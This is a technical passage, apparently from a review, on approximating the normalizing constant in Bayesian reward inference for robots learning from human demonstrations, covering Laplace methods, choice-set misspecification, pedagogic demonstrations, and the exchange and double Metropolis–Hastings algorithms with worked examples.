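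Restricting the weights to unit length does not stop Z_max from giving flatter directions a higher likelihood. Let R = −θ₁x² − θ₂y², where x is a robot's distance from a line and y is the tilt of the cup it carries, and let the person's true weights be (0.6, 0.8). Under candidate weights (θ₁, θ₂), the average of β times the regret is θ₁/1.2 + θ₂/1.6. This average is 1 for the true weights and 0.625 for (0, 1), the lowest value for any non-negative weights of length one. After ten typical demonstrations, Z_max therefore makes (0, 1) about 42 times as probable as the true weights, and the robot concludes that the person cares only about the tilt. The exact likelihood rules this out, because someone indifferent to x would wander far from the line.

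Z_max cannot be used to infer β either. Its log likelihood is −β times the total regret, which is highest at β = 0 unless the demonstrations are perfect, so anyone who demonstrates imperfectly would appear to act at random. Including the dimension term, which cancels when β is fixed, prevents this and makes the most probable β equal to d/2 divided by the average regret.

### Methods that keep the curvature

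Hoegerman and Losey cite three papers for the maximum approach, but only one, *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), uses Z_max as defined above. It applies Laplace's method but omits the determinant, dividing by the exponentiated maximum alone. The robot learns from a series of linked pushes, and the quantity being maximized includes a penalty on the person's effort, proportional to the squared force. This penalty has the same curvature for every θ, so the more weight it has, the less the total curvature depends on θ and the less the missing determinant matters.

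Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use a different approximation. They expand the reward around the demonstration instead of the best trajectory, so they never need to find the best one. Let g be the slope of the total reward with respect to the person's actions and H the Hessian of −R, both measured at the demonstration, with β folded into the reward. The slope is generally not zero there, and the Gaussian integral gives

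log P(ξ|θ) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π

The quadratic that matches the reward at the demonstration peaks ½ gᵀH⁻¹g above the demonstration's reward. The first term therefore estimates the regret from local information, and the second is the sharpness term that Z_max lacks. The formula is exact for R = −a·x². It also determines the scale of θ, because doubling θ doubles the regret but adds (d/2) log 2 to the sharpness term.

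Using only local information means assuming that the person chose well among similar trajectories, rather than among all possible ones. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on an unnecessarily long route. Z_max compares this drive with the best route, so using it may lead to the inference that the driver dislikes the faster road. Levine and Koltun's method compares the drive only with small variations on it. This suits people who adjust their behaviour locally, but it discards the evidence in a deliberate choice between routes.

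The calculation is also much faster than planning. Solving for H⁻¹g takes time proportional to the cube of the number of action variables, and Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear time in the length of the path by approximating the dynamics as linear. With linear rewards, g and H are weighted sums of one gradient and one Hessian per feature, so a Metropolis–Hastings program could compute these gradients and Hessians once and reuse them for every θ. Levine and Koltun search for a single best θ rather than sampling.

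The formula fails when the demonstration lies in a valley or on a saddle of the reward, because the quadratic then has no peak and the integral diverges. Levine and Koltun handle this by adding an artificial feature with zero slope and uniform curvature. They double its weight until every demonstration sits on a peak, then gradually force the weight back to zero during the optimization. This works for finding one θ, but a Bayesian sampler would need its own rule for rewards that put the demonstration in a valley. Assigning those rewards zero probability could exclude plausible ones. The formula also fails on the cup reward, which is linear in the angle and so has no curvature.

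The third citation is *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), about robots that help a person control them. An earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), gives the derivation. The robot observes the first part of a movement, from a start S to the current position U, and infers which object the person is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa apply the Laplace approximation around the lowest-cost path and keep the Hessians, dropping them only when the cost is quadratic, which makes the Hessian constant. The score for each goal is then the negative of the regret of going through U. This regret is the cost so far plus the lowest cost of getting from U to the goal, minus the lowest cost of getting from S to the goal.

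Their condition is right for goals, because moving the endpoint of a path shifts the peak without changing its curvature. It doesn't carry over to reward weights, because the Hessian of a quadratic reward such as −a·x² is −2a, which changes with the parameter the robot is trying to learn.

Levine and Koltun expand around the observed data, but Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 derivation expands around the optimal path. *Diversity in Action* (2020), a paper on inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, describes both methods as Laplace approximations around the observed data.

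Bobu and colleagues, whom Hoegerman and Losey list under sampling, also use the Laplace approximation, in two different ways. When a person pushes the robot, the program first estimates β by comparing the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the features by the same amount. An appendix derives this likelihood with the Hessian included. The determinant does not depend on β, so it drops out, but the dimension term remains and gives

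β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of components in the push and λ is the weight on effort. An efficient push produces a high β, and the robot learns more from it.

For θ, they drop the Hessian and expand around the robot's current trajectory ξ_R. In terms of rewards, the likelihood of a corrected trajectory ξ becomes exp(θ·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ_R))). This differs from using Z_max because ξ_R is optimal for the robot's current estimate of θ, not for each candidate θ. The likelihood has the same form as ignoring the normalizer with the features centred on ξ_R, and a Gaussian prior around the current estimate keeps θ from growing without limit. At the current estimate, though, its log has the same slope with respect to θ as the Z_max log likelihood. Each correction is therefore one step towards lower regret, which is reasonable as long as the steps stay small.

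### One planning problem for each proposed reward

Computing Z_max requires solving a planning problem to find R*(θ), which changes with θ. Metropolis–Hastings therefore needs a new solution for every proposal, including the ones it rejects. If each plan takes one second, 10,000 proposals take 2.8 hours. With the stored set of 1,000 sampled trajectories, the same number of proposals took about ten seconds.

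Li and colleagues do this computation before the interaction. Their optimizer picks push times at random, uses gradient steps to find the best forces for those times, and stores the maximum for several sampled values of θ. During the task, the robot only has to compute the numerator. A coarse grid of rewards also reduces computation. Bobu and colleagues use 19 weight vectors for three features in their demonstration experiments, and computing Z_max on that grid would take only 19 plans.

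If each trajectory's reward is linear in θ, a designer can bound R* between the stored values of θ. R*(θ) is the highest of these rewards, so R* is convex. Between two stored values of θ, R* is therefore no higher than the straight line joining its values at those two points. It is also no lower than the reward of any stored trajectory. Where these bounds are close together, the designer doesn't need to compute a new plan. In the nine-trajectory example, the best trajectory for any given θ is always one of the four corner trajectories, so storing those four gives Z_max exactly.

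Planning takes most of the computation, so dropping the curvature term saves little. A determinant for 140 variables takes about a million arithmetic operations, which a laptop does in milliseconds. If the best trajectory is smooth and away from any limits, a robot that has already planned it can add −½ log|H(θ)| with almost no extra computation. But good robot trajectories often press against a joint limit or the edge of an obstacle, where the Gaussian formula fails as it does for the cup.

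Planners for robot arms usually guarantee only a local optimum, a trajectory that no small change can improve. If the planner's trajectory for some θ falls short of the true best by δ, the computed Z_max is too small by a factor of exp(βδ), and the likelihood of K demonstrations is too large by a factor of exp(Kβδ). With δ = 0.2, β = 5 and ten demonstrations, the likelihood is about 22,000 times too large. The error always raises the likelihood of the θ on which the planner failed, so the sampler tends to move to such rewards and stay there.

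Whether this happens can depend on where the search starts. Bobu and colleagues report that the solver they use to find the smallest push can return a poor result from a bad initial guess, though starting from a push of zero worked reasonably well. Starting each plan from the previous θ's solution is faster, but it can keep the planner in the same local optimum from one reward to the next.

If a demonstration earns more reward than the planned trajectory, its computed regret is negative and the planner has failed to find the best trajectory. The robot can prevent negative regret by including the demonstrations among the candidates for the maximum, along with every trajectory it has planned for other rewards. Checking a stored trajectory takes one product, θ·Φ(ξ), and a larger pool of candidates can only bring the computed maximum closer to the true one. The pool should be complete before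 sampling begins, because otherwise the posterior changes while the chain is running.

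## Which trajectories should the normalizer count?

Z(θ) is an integral over the choice set, the trajectories that the designer assumes the person chose among. The designer has to decide which trajectories belong in that set and how to weight them, even with a perfect planner or unlimited samples. So far the choice set has included every possible trajectory, all weighted equally. But people overlook some options and can't physically manage others. Equal weighting also depends on how the trajectories are described. Equal steps in a robot arm's joint angles are not equal steps in the position of its hand, so weighting equally by joint angle gives a different integral from weighting equally by hand position.

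### Ten near-copies of a bad route

Suppose that A and B from the first example are a good route that earns 1 and a bad route that earns 0. At β = 1, the good route has a probability of 73 per cent, as before. If we add ten routes that differ from the bad one by a few centimetres and also earn 0, the probability of the good route drops to e/(e + 11) ≈ 20 per cent, although the person's preferences and rationality have not changed.

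The copies also change what the robot learns. Let θ₁ be the reward just described and θ₂ a reward under which all routes are equally good, and suppose the two have equal prior probability. The table gives the robot's belief in θ₁ after it observes one choice.

| Observed choice | Two routes | Twelve routes |
|---|---|---|
| The good route | 59% | 70% |
| One particular bad route | 35% | 47% |

With the copies included, the robot learns more from the good route and less from a bad one.

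Whether this is a mistake depends on where the person's errors come from. If an unsteady hand puts them on a random trajectory, they are more likely to go whichever way has more trajectories. If they first decide which way to go, the number of trajectories each way should hardly matter.

Economists raised this objection to the choice rule behind the noisily rational model as early as 1960. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, brought it to robotics, where near-copies are unavoidable because trajectories form a continuum. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's score by the density of trajectories with similar features:

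P(ξ|θ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ,θ)) / d(ξ)

d(ξ) = ∫ exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²) dξ′

In the example, if the eleven bad routes count as identical, each has a density of 11. Together they weigh as much as one route, and the good route's probability returns to 73 per cent. If each pair of bad routes is only half similar, each bad route has a density of 6 and the good route's probability is 60 per cent.

The density of the demonstrated trajectory does not depend on θ, so it cancels from the posterior, and LESS changes reward inference only through the normalizer. The normalizer becomes an integral over the feature totals that occur, and the number of trajectories sharing each total has little effect on it. In the earlier counterexample with three trajectories at +1 and one at −1, LESS with a small bandwidth would make Z(+1) and Z(−1) equal.

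The bandwidth σ determines which trajectories count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose it by maximizing the likelihood of a set of sampled trajectories under the estimated density. The likelihood as they write it includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. It therefore has no maximum unless the designer leaves those self-similarity terms out.

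The evidence about people comes from an online study with a small grid. In the control group, 47.5 per cent chose the left of two equally long routes around an obstacle. Another group of 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. The noisily rational model predicts 23 per cent and LESS predicts 47.5. The observed share differs significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. However, the test treats the control figure as exact, although it came from about 40 people. Accounting for that sampling error makes the evidence against the noisily rational model borderline significant.

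In simulation, each model inferred rewards better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so the simulations don't show how people choose. With a real seven-joint arm the true reward was unknown, so Bobu and colleagues measured consistency by repeating the inference with ten different sets of sampled trajectories and comparing the posteriors. When the task was to keep coffee away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the ordinary model for single demonstrations with up to 100 samples, but not with 300. When they pooled demonstrations from all 12 participants, the ordinary model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the ordinary model's posterior, which makes it stable but not necessarily right.

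Near-copies are also a concern in training language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of responses. Each normalizer has only two terms and is exact, but near-duplicates still shift the scores because the standard method behaves much like a Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it beats. Like LESS, the remedy gives less weight to responses from crowded regions. The learned reward is then stable when near-duplicates are added, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly with the responses. Merging exact duplicates is easier, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that generated text seldom repeats exactly.

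### When the robot is wrong about the options

Reweighting trajectories does not help if the person never considered them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they are the only ones the shopper notices. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap ones concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

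They tested such errors in four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real choice set. "Best trajectory" means the best one in either set. Each row covers 24 runs.

| Robot's set compared with the person's | Could the person show the best trajectory? | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
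|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median loss was zero in every row. The high mean in the last row comes from a few runs with large losses, and the worst of these, with a loss of 24.7, accounts for half of it. In such cases the person's demonstration can be the worst trajectory in the robot's set. One simulated person had only two routes available, both poor, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The other routes in the robot's set were all shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

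Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards a large choice set. This makes the disastrous combination less likely, and in their results a larger set helped slightly when the person could show the best trajectory. The second reason is weak, because a mean of −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs is indistinguishable from zero. They also prove that the expected loss is zero if the two sets are drawn symmetrically and the person would choose the same trajectory from either. This theorem does not apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction, because the sets are then not drawn symmetrically.

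A larger set also made the results worse when the person could not show the best trajectory. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Including that one route reduced the reward by 0.67.

### People who cannot show what they want

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. They study people who steer a robot arm with a joystick and often can't make it do what they want. If the robot assumes these people could have demonstrated any trajectory, it will mistake their limitations for preferences.

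The cup example shows the effect with exact normalizers. Suppose the person wants the cup upright but cannot tilt it beyond 0.4 radians (23 degrees), so they show 0.4. At β = 1 the robot's belief depends on the angles it thinks were available:

| Assumed range of angles (radians) | Belief that the person wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| 0 to π/2 | 37% |
| 0 to 0.4 (correct) | 79% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 58% |
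| 0.3 to 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.4 only | 50% |

The full range leads to the wrong answer, while the ranges that are too narrow leave the robot close to its prior. Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for a perfectly rational person (the limit β → ∞). In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's choice set becomes certain of the wrong reward, and one that underestimates it learns nothing. If the set is too small, the demonstration is still the best trajectory in it under the true reward, so the robot can never rule that reward out.

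The guarantee does not hold for people whose demonstrations are noisy. Suppose someone who can use the whole range wants the cup horizontal but shows 0.1 radians. A robot that assumes the full range gives horizontal a probability of 91 per cent. A robot that mistakes the small error for the limit of the person's ability, and so assumes they could only reach angles from 0 to 0.1, gives it 42 per cent, which is below the prior.

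Jonnavittula and Losey also prove that overestimating the set makes the robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that robots with too small a set tended to be overconfident. The proof relies on likelihoods that are either 0 or 1, so adding an alternative can only eliminate rewards. At finite β, adding an alternative can raise or lower the robot's confidence. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0 under θ₁, and the reverse under θ₂. If the person chooses A, the belief in θ₁ at β = 1 is 73 per cent. If the person could also have chosen C, which earns 1 under θ₁ and 0 under θ₂, the correct belief is 67 per cent, so a robot that overlooked C is overconfident.

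The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues' results show that a larger set is harmful when the person cannot show the best trajectory. The worst failures they report happened when the robot's set contained no trajectories worse than the demonstration, and Jonnavittula and Losey's method is designed to supply such trajectories.

It would be simplest to wait for the person to reveal what they can do, but people who are trying to do well seldom show their worst. If someone with β = 5 can either tilt a mug or flip it over, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. The method therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration in three ways:

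- It adds random deformations, as if the person's hand had slipped.
- It looks for a similar trajectory that needs fewer joystick inputs.
- It looks for a similar trajectory in which the inputs change less over time.

The normalizer is the sum over the demonstrations and these alternatives. (Hoegerman and Losey cite this method as sampling uniformly from the whole trajectory space, which it does not do.)

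Ten students tested it on a seven-joint arm, giving three to five demonstrations for each of three tasks. The robot recovered the intended weights more accurately than when it assumed the person could show anything, or when it used random deformations alone. But each task was set up so that users could not demonstrate what they wanted, so the study does not show how much accuracy the method would lose with skilled users who could.

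### Comparing only with nearby trajectories

The cup table shows why random deformations alone did worse. The range from 0.3 to 0.5 surrounds the demonstration evenly, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. The range from 0 to 0.4 is informative because everything in it is less upright than the demonstration.

A short expansion gives the general rule. Let the alternatives be small random deformations of the demonstration with mean zero and covariance Σ. Let g be the slope of the reward at the demonstration and H the Hessian of −R there. Up to a constant,

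log P(ξ|θ) ≈ (β/2) tr(HΣ) − (β²/2) gᵀΣg

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term favours rewards that put the demonstration on a sharp peak. The second counts against rewards that a small change would have increased.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues sampled only near the demonstration, without importance weights. This approach thus assumes that the person could have made any small adjustment and would have made the helpful ones. Like Levine and Koltun's method, it leaves out distant alternatives. It is also wrong about the joystick user, who may be unable to make even a small improvement.

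### Corrections that build on one another

When a person corrects a robot several times, the alternatives to each correction depend on the earlier corrections. Li and colleagues describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without the second infers that the bag's shape does not matter.

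This is why Hoegerman and Losey normalize over whole datasets of corrections, which gives the likelihood

P(D|θ) = exp(βR(D,θ)) / ∫ exp(βR(D′,θ)) dD′

Li and colleagues' reward for a sequence, in this notation, is

R(D,θ) = Σᵢ α^(K−i) R(ξᵢ,θ) − γ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²

Here ξᵢ is the robot's planned trajectory after the i-th correction and aᵢ is the force the person applied. An α below 1 gives earlier trajectories less weight, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Each force deforms the previous trajectory in proportion to the force's size, so penalizing effort also penalizes changes to the trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey's version subtracts the squared distance ‖ξᵢ − ξᵢ₋₁‖² directly.

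A small version of the bag problem shows what the longer normalizer does. Each arm is at its start or at the goal, and each correction moves one arm or neither. Each arm at the goal adds 1 to the reward. The bag is misshapen when only one arm is at the goal, which subtracts 2 from the reward under θ₁ and nothing under θ₂. The person moves one arm to the goal and then the other. We set β = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0, with equal priors.

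If the robot treats the corrections as independent, it compares each one with the other moves available at that step. The likelihoods are 0.212 × 0.844 ≈ 0.179 for θ₁ and 0.422 × 0.665 ≈ 0.281 for θ₂, so the belief that the person cares about the bag falls to 39 per cent. If it instead compares the whole sequence with the other eight possible sequences, the likelihoods are 0.332 and 0.301, and the belief rises to 53 per cent. Someone who cares about the bag still has to misshape it briefly to get both arms to the goal, and the normalizer over whole sequences accounts for this. Setting α to one half raises the belief to 56 per cent.

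In Li and colleagues' experiment with real robot arms, nine people each gave five sequences of corrections, and the robot chose among three candidate rewards. It chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when it considered the whole sequence, 53 per cent when it used only the final trajectory, and 31 per cent, about chance, when it treated the corrections as independent. Hoegerman and Losey's user study also found lower error from treating corrections as dependent.

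The sequence normalizer still needs a choice set. In that study, Hoegerman and Losey generated alternative sequences by randomly moving the waypoints of the robot's initial trajectory, so the set again favours behaviour near that trajectory.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may choose a trajectory because it is informative, even if another would earn more reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared in 2016, model this by replacing the reward in the likelihood with the belief of an observer:

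P_show(ξ|θ) = P_obs(θ|ξ)^η / Σ P_obs(θ|ξ′)^η, summed over all ξ′ in the choice set

P_obs(θ|ξ) is the posterior of an observer who assumes the person is simply doing the task. The exponent η sets how strongly the person favours convincing demonstrations. The new normalizer adds up how convincing every alternative trajectory would have been, and computing each term requires an ordinary posterior with its own normalizers. Ho and colleagues keep this manageable on small grids by considering only short trajectories that are not too improbable.

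*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example of the difference. A robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on grass is too. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses either surface with equal probability. If it isn't, they always use the pavement. A robot that starts with equal priors and assumes the person is just walking gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3 after seeing them on the pavement, and 1 after seeing them on the grass. A teacher with η = 1 who wants to convey that grass is allowed therefore walks on it three times out of four. A robot that assumes the person is teaching lowers the probability to 1/5 when it sees them on the pavement.

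People do change their behaviour in this way. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Those whose route would be shown to a learner revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing the task. The first group often looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe. An ordinary algorithm that assumed no teaching also learned the rewards better from the first group's routes.

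Using the teaching likelihood is riskier than this suggests. Milli and Dragan prove that interpreting an ordinary person as a teacher never gives a better result than interpreting a teacher as an ordinary person. This follows because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well as an ordinary person with a robot that models people as ordinary. An ordinary person, in turn, does at least as well with that robot as with one that models people as teachers, because the first robot's model of the person is correct.

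On data from the tile experiment, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, and this variation does more harm to the robot that relies on teaching. Estimating separately how much each person teaches made no difference. They point out that a model can predict people's demonstrations more accurately and still lead to worse inferences about their rewards.

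Records of expert decisions, such as those from healthcare, sometimes omit information the decision-maker could see. A sensible treatment can then look like a poor choice among the recorded options, and the inferred reward may be misleading. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

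## Can the normalizer be cancelled or avoided instead of estimated?

The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues cancels the Z(θ) terms that inferring a reward requires, using the fact that a person whose reward is known can be simulated without computing Z(θ). For each proposed reward, the algorithm simulates one extra trajectory, whose normalizers cancel those of the demonstration.

### The exchange algorithm

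Suppose there is one demonstration ξ and the chain is currently at θ. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Propose a nearby θ′.
2. Simulate an auxiliary trajectory w under θ′, so that w has probability P(w|θ′).
3. Compute the acceptance ratio a given below.
4. Move to θ′ with probability a, or for certain if a exceeds 1. Discard w in either case.

The ratio is the usual Metropolis–Hastings ratio with one extra factor for w, in which θ and θ′ have changed places:

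a = (P(θ′) P(ξ|θ′) P(w|θ)) / (P(θ) P(ξ|θ) P(w|θ′))

The numerator now contains one likelihood under θ′ and one under θ, and so does the denominator. Both therefore contain the factor 1/(Z(θ)Z(θ′)), which cancels:

a = P(θ′)/P(θ) × exp(β[R(ξ,θ′) − R(ξ,θ)] − β[R(w,θ′) − R(w,θ)])

For a linear reward, the exponent simplifies to β(θ′ − θ)·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(w)). The algorithm compares the demonstrated feature totals with simulated ones, much as Ziebart and colleagues' method compares them with expected totals. Moving a feature's zero point shifts Φ(ξ) and Φ(w) equally, so the exponent stays the same.

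In the cup example, suppose β = 1, the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, and the chain always proposes the other hypothesis. The horizontal reward minus the upright reward is −3.43 − 6s at angle s. When the chain is at "upright" and proposes "horizontal", the −3.43 cancels and a = exp(6w), which is at least 1, so the chain always moves. In the other direction a = exp(−6w), where w is now the angle of a simulated person who wants the cup upright. The average of exp(−6w) over such people is 0.0525, so the chain spends a fraction 1/(1 + 0.0525) of its time at "horizontal", which matches the exact belief of 95.0 per cent.

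### Why one random draw does no harm

Murray and colleagues point out that the factor contributed by w is a one-sample estimate of the missing ratio:

Z(θ)/Z(θ′) ≈ exp(βR(w,θ)) / exp(βR(w,θ′)), with w drawn under θ′

Estimating the normalizer afresh at every step flattened the posterior in an earlier example, so it may seem surprising that an estimate from a single trajectory gives the exact answer. The reason is that the errors in the two directions balance. Consider how often the chain, once it has settled into the posterior, moves from θ to θ′ by way of a particular w. Apart from the probability of proposing the move, which is the same both ways, the rate is

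P(θ|ξ) P(w|θ′) min(1, a) = min(P(θ)P(ξ|θ)P(w|θ′), P(θ′)P(ξ|θ′)P(w|θ)) / P(ξ)

Swapping θ and θ′ only swaps the two terms inside the minimum, so moves through w are equally frequent in both directions. Summing over all w shows that the chain leaves the posterior unchanged.

In the earlier example, the estimate doubled or halved the acceptance ratio with equal probability, which reduced the odds from 4:1 to 3.2:1. If it had doubled the ratio a third of the time and halved it otherwise, the odds would have stayed at 4:1. The exchange algorithm's errors always balance this way.

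However, the noise makes the chain reject more proposals. When the person shows 22.5 degrees in the cup example, the exchange algorithm gives the exact belief of 64 per cent but changes hypothesis only 37 per cent as often as a chain that uses the exact Z(θ). A robot would therefore have to run it for longer to get the same precision.

Small steps reduce this loss. As θ′ approaches θ, w scores almost equally under the two rewards and a tends to 1. An earlier algorithm by Møller and colleagues lacks this property because it compares both rewards with a fixed estimate of θ made in advance. In a test on Gaussian data with small proposals, Murray and colleagues found that the exchange algorithm needed only a few intermediate steps to accept as often as a chain with exact normalizers. These steps, which they call bridging, gradually adjust the simulated data towards what θ would produce. On a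 harder problem, a 10 × 30 lattice of interacting spins, bridging justified its extra computation only when they used a single step.

Simulating several auxiliary trajectories and averaging their ratios also reduces the noise. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* describes this generalized version. Unlike the single-draw version, it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws, because averaging breaks the symmetry between the two directions. Even the single-draw version can explore slowly, as Alquier and colleagues warn in *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014).

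### Exact draws are the obstacle

The proof requires w to be an exact draw from P(w|θ′). On a small grid, the backward recursion from the first section gives exact draws, but it also gives Z(θ′), so the exchange algorithm is unnecessary there.

Rejection sampling needs no normalizer. The robot picks a trajectory uniformly at random, keeps it with probability exp(−β × regret), and otherwise tries again. For the cup at β = 1, this takes 7.9 attempts on average with the horizontal reward and 2.0 with the upright one. For a trajectory of ten independent cup angles with the horizontal reward, it takes about 900 million attempts on average. The robot also needs a planner that finds the true best trajectory in order to compute the regret.

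Statisticians have the same difficulty with their own models. Haran and colleagues could not draw exact samples in any of their worked examples. The usual substitute is the last state of a long Metropolis–Hastings run, which *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) calls a pragmatic alternative.

### Double Metropolis–Hastings

In 2010 Liang proposed replacing the exact draw w with the last state of a second, inner chain. The outer chain moves through rewards. At each proposal θ′, the inner chain moves through trajectories for a fixed number of steps. It accepts or rejects each move using only differences in reward under θ′, so it does not need Z(θ′) either.

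Hoegerman and Losey adapted this to reward learning. Their inner chain starts from a randomly chosen demonstration and repeatedly proposes a nearby trajectory ξ″ to replace the current ξ′. It accepts the proposal with probability exp(β(R(ξ″,θ′) − R(ξ′,θ′))), or with certainty if the reward rises. The designer has to choose β, the number of outer and inner iterations, and how far a proposed reward or trajectory can be from the current one.

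The number of inner iterations determines how much the robot learns. With zero inner iterations, the auxiliary trajectory is the demonstration itself. For a single demonstration, the two reward differences in the acceptance ratio then cancel, leaving P(θ′)/P(θ), so the chain samples from the prior and the robot learns nothing from the demonstration.

An inner chain that is too short has a milder version of this fault. Suppose the person's choice x follows a bell curve centred on θ, and the inner chain ends, on average, at a fraction r of the demonstration's original distance from θ′. With small outer steps, the outer chain samples from a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1 − r. If each inner step leaves 90 per cent of the distance, r is 0.35 after ten steps, and ten demonstrations count as about six and a half. After 50 steps, r is half a per cent and the loss is negligible.

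Running the inner chain for longer does not help if it cannot reach some of the alternatives. A chain that changes a path slightly at each step may never get from one side of an obstacle to the other, especially at high β, when it rejects almost every path through the obstacle. It then samples only trajectories on the demonstration's side, and the outer chain samples from a posterior whose normalizer counts only those. In the first example, where the person chose A over B, an inner chain that started at A and could not reach B would leave the belief in θ₁ at 50 per cent instead of raising it to 59.

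Hoegerman and Losey describe their method as learning the reward asymptotically, which requires the inner chain to grow along with the outer one. According to Haran and colleagues, this is impractical, and with a fixed inner length the method is inexact however long the outer chain runs. Standard convergence checks do not detect this error because they test only whether the outer chain has settled, and it can settle on the wrong distribution. A designer can double the inner length and see whether the posterior moves, but this test will miss an obstacle that the inner chain cannot cross at either length.

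Hoegerman and Losey report that double Metropolis–Hastings took 20 per cent longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of iterations, which does not guarantee the same accuracy. They measured this on the cup example, where a trajectory is one angle and takes almost no time to score. On a robot arm, every inner step requires a new simulated trajectory. If each outer iteration has 100 inner steps of 10 milliseconds each, 10,000 outer iterations take 2.8 hours, compared with about ten seconds for the stored set of 1,000 samples described earlier.

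### One auxiliary trajectory or K?

With K demonstrations, the likelihood contains Z(θ)^K, and the exchange algorithm needs K independent auxiliary trajectories to cancel it. Murray and colleagues draw N exact samples for N observations in their Gaussian test. Hoegerman and Losey's printed rule instead draws one auxiliary trajectory and raises its factor to the power K. The normalizers cancel algebraically in both versions, but the two do not sample from the same posterior.

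A problem with two trajectories, 1 and 0, shows the difference. A person with reward a picks trajectory 1 half the time, and a person with reward b picks it 90 per cent of the time. The two rewards have equal priors, the person demonstrates trajectory 1 twice, and the chain always proposes the other reward. The exact posterior probability of a is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.81) = 0.236.

From a, both versions always accept the move to b. From b, the acceptance probability depends on what the robot simulates under a:

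| Version | Simulated under a | Probability | Accepts with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| | one of each | 0.50 | 0.111 |
| | 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| One draw used twice | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 0.012 |

With two draws, the chain leaves b with probability 0.309, so it spends 0.309/1.309 = 0.236 of its time at a, the correct fraction. With one draw used twice, it leaves b with probability 0.506 and spends 0.336 of its time at a.

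More data widens the discrepancy. If the person demonstrates trajectory 1 ten times, the exact probability of a is 0.3 per cent. The reused draw gives 33 per cent, and it can never give less than a third, because half of the simulations under a produce trajectory 1 and the chain then always accepts the proposed move. In the cup example, three horizontal demonstrations at β = 1 should give odds of about 6,900 to 1, but the reused draw gives 65 to 1.

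The failure occurs because the symmetry argument no longer holds. The robot still draws w with probability P(w|θ′), but the acceptance ratio contains that probability raised to the power K, so swapping θ and θ′ no longer swaps the two terms.

Reusing one draw causes less error when the steps are small. If a person with reward b picked trajectory 1 only 60 per cent of the time, the exact probability of a after two demonstrations would be 41.0 per cent, and the reused draw would give 41.9. When θ is continuous and the prior is flat, an outer step as long as the posterior's standard deviation adds noise of about 1 to the log acceptance ratio with K independent draws, and about √K with one draw reused. Reusing a draw is therefore nearly correct only if the steps are much shorter than the posterior's standard deviation divided by √K, and steps that short make the chain slow to explore.

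This criticism applies to the printed rule, and the code used for the published experiments may have done something else. Printed pseudocode is weak evidence of what that code did. *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hoegerman, 2024), a master's thesis that includes the same work, repeats the equation with the single auxiliary trajectory, but its pseudocode divides one reward by another where the equation requires a difference.

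The problem does not arise for corrections that build on one another. The likelihood of such a sequence has a single normalizer over whole datasets, so exactly one auxiliary dataset is needed. But the inner chain then has to move through sequences of K trajectories, a much larger space.

### Unbiased estimates and smaller normalizers

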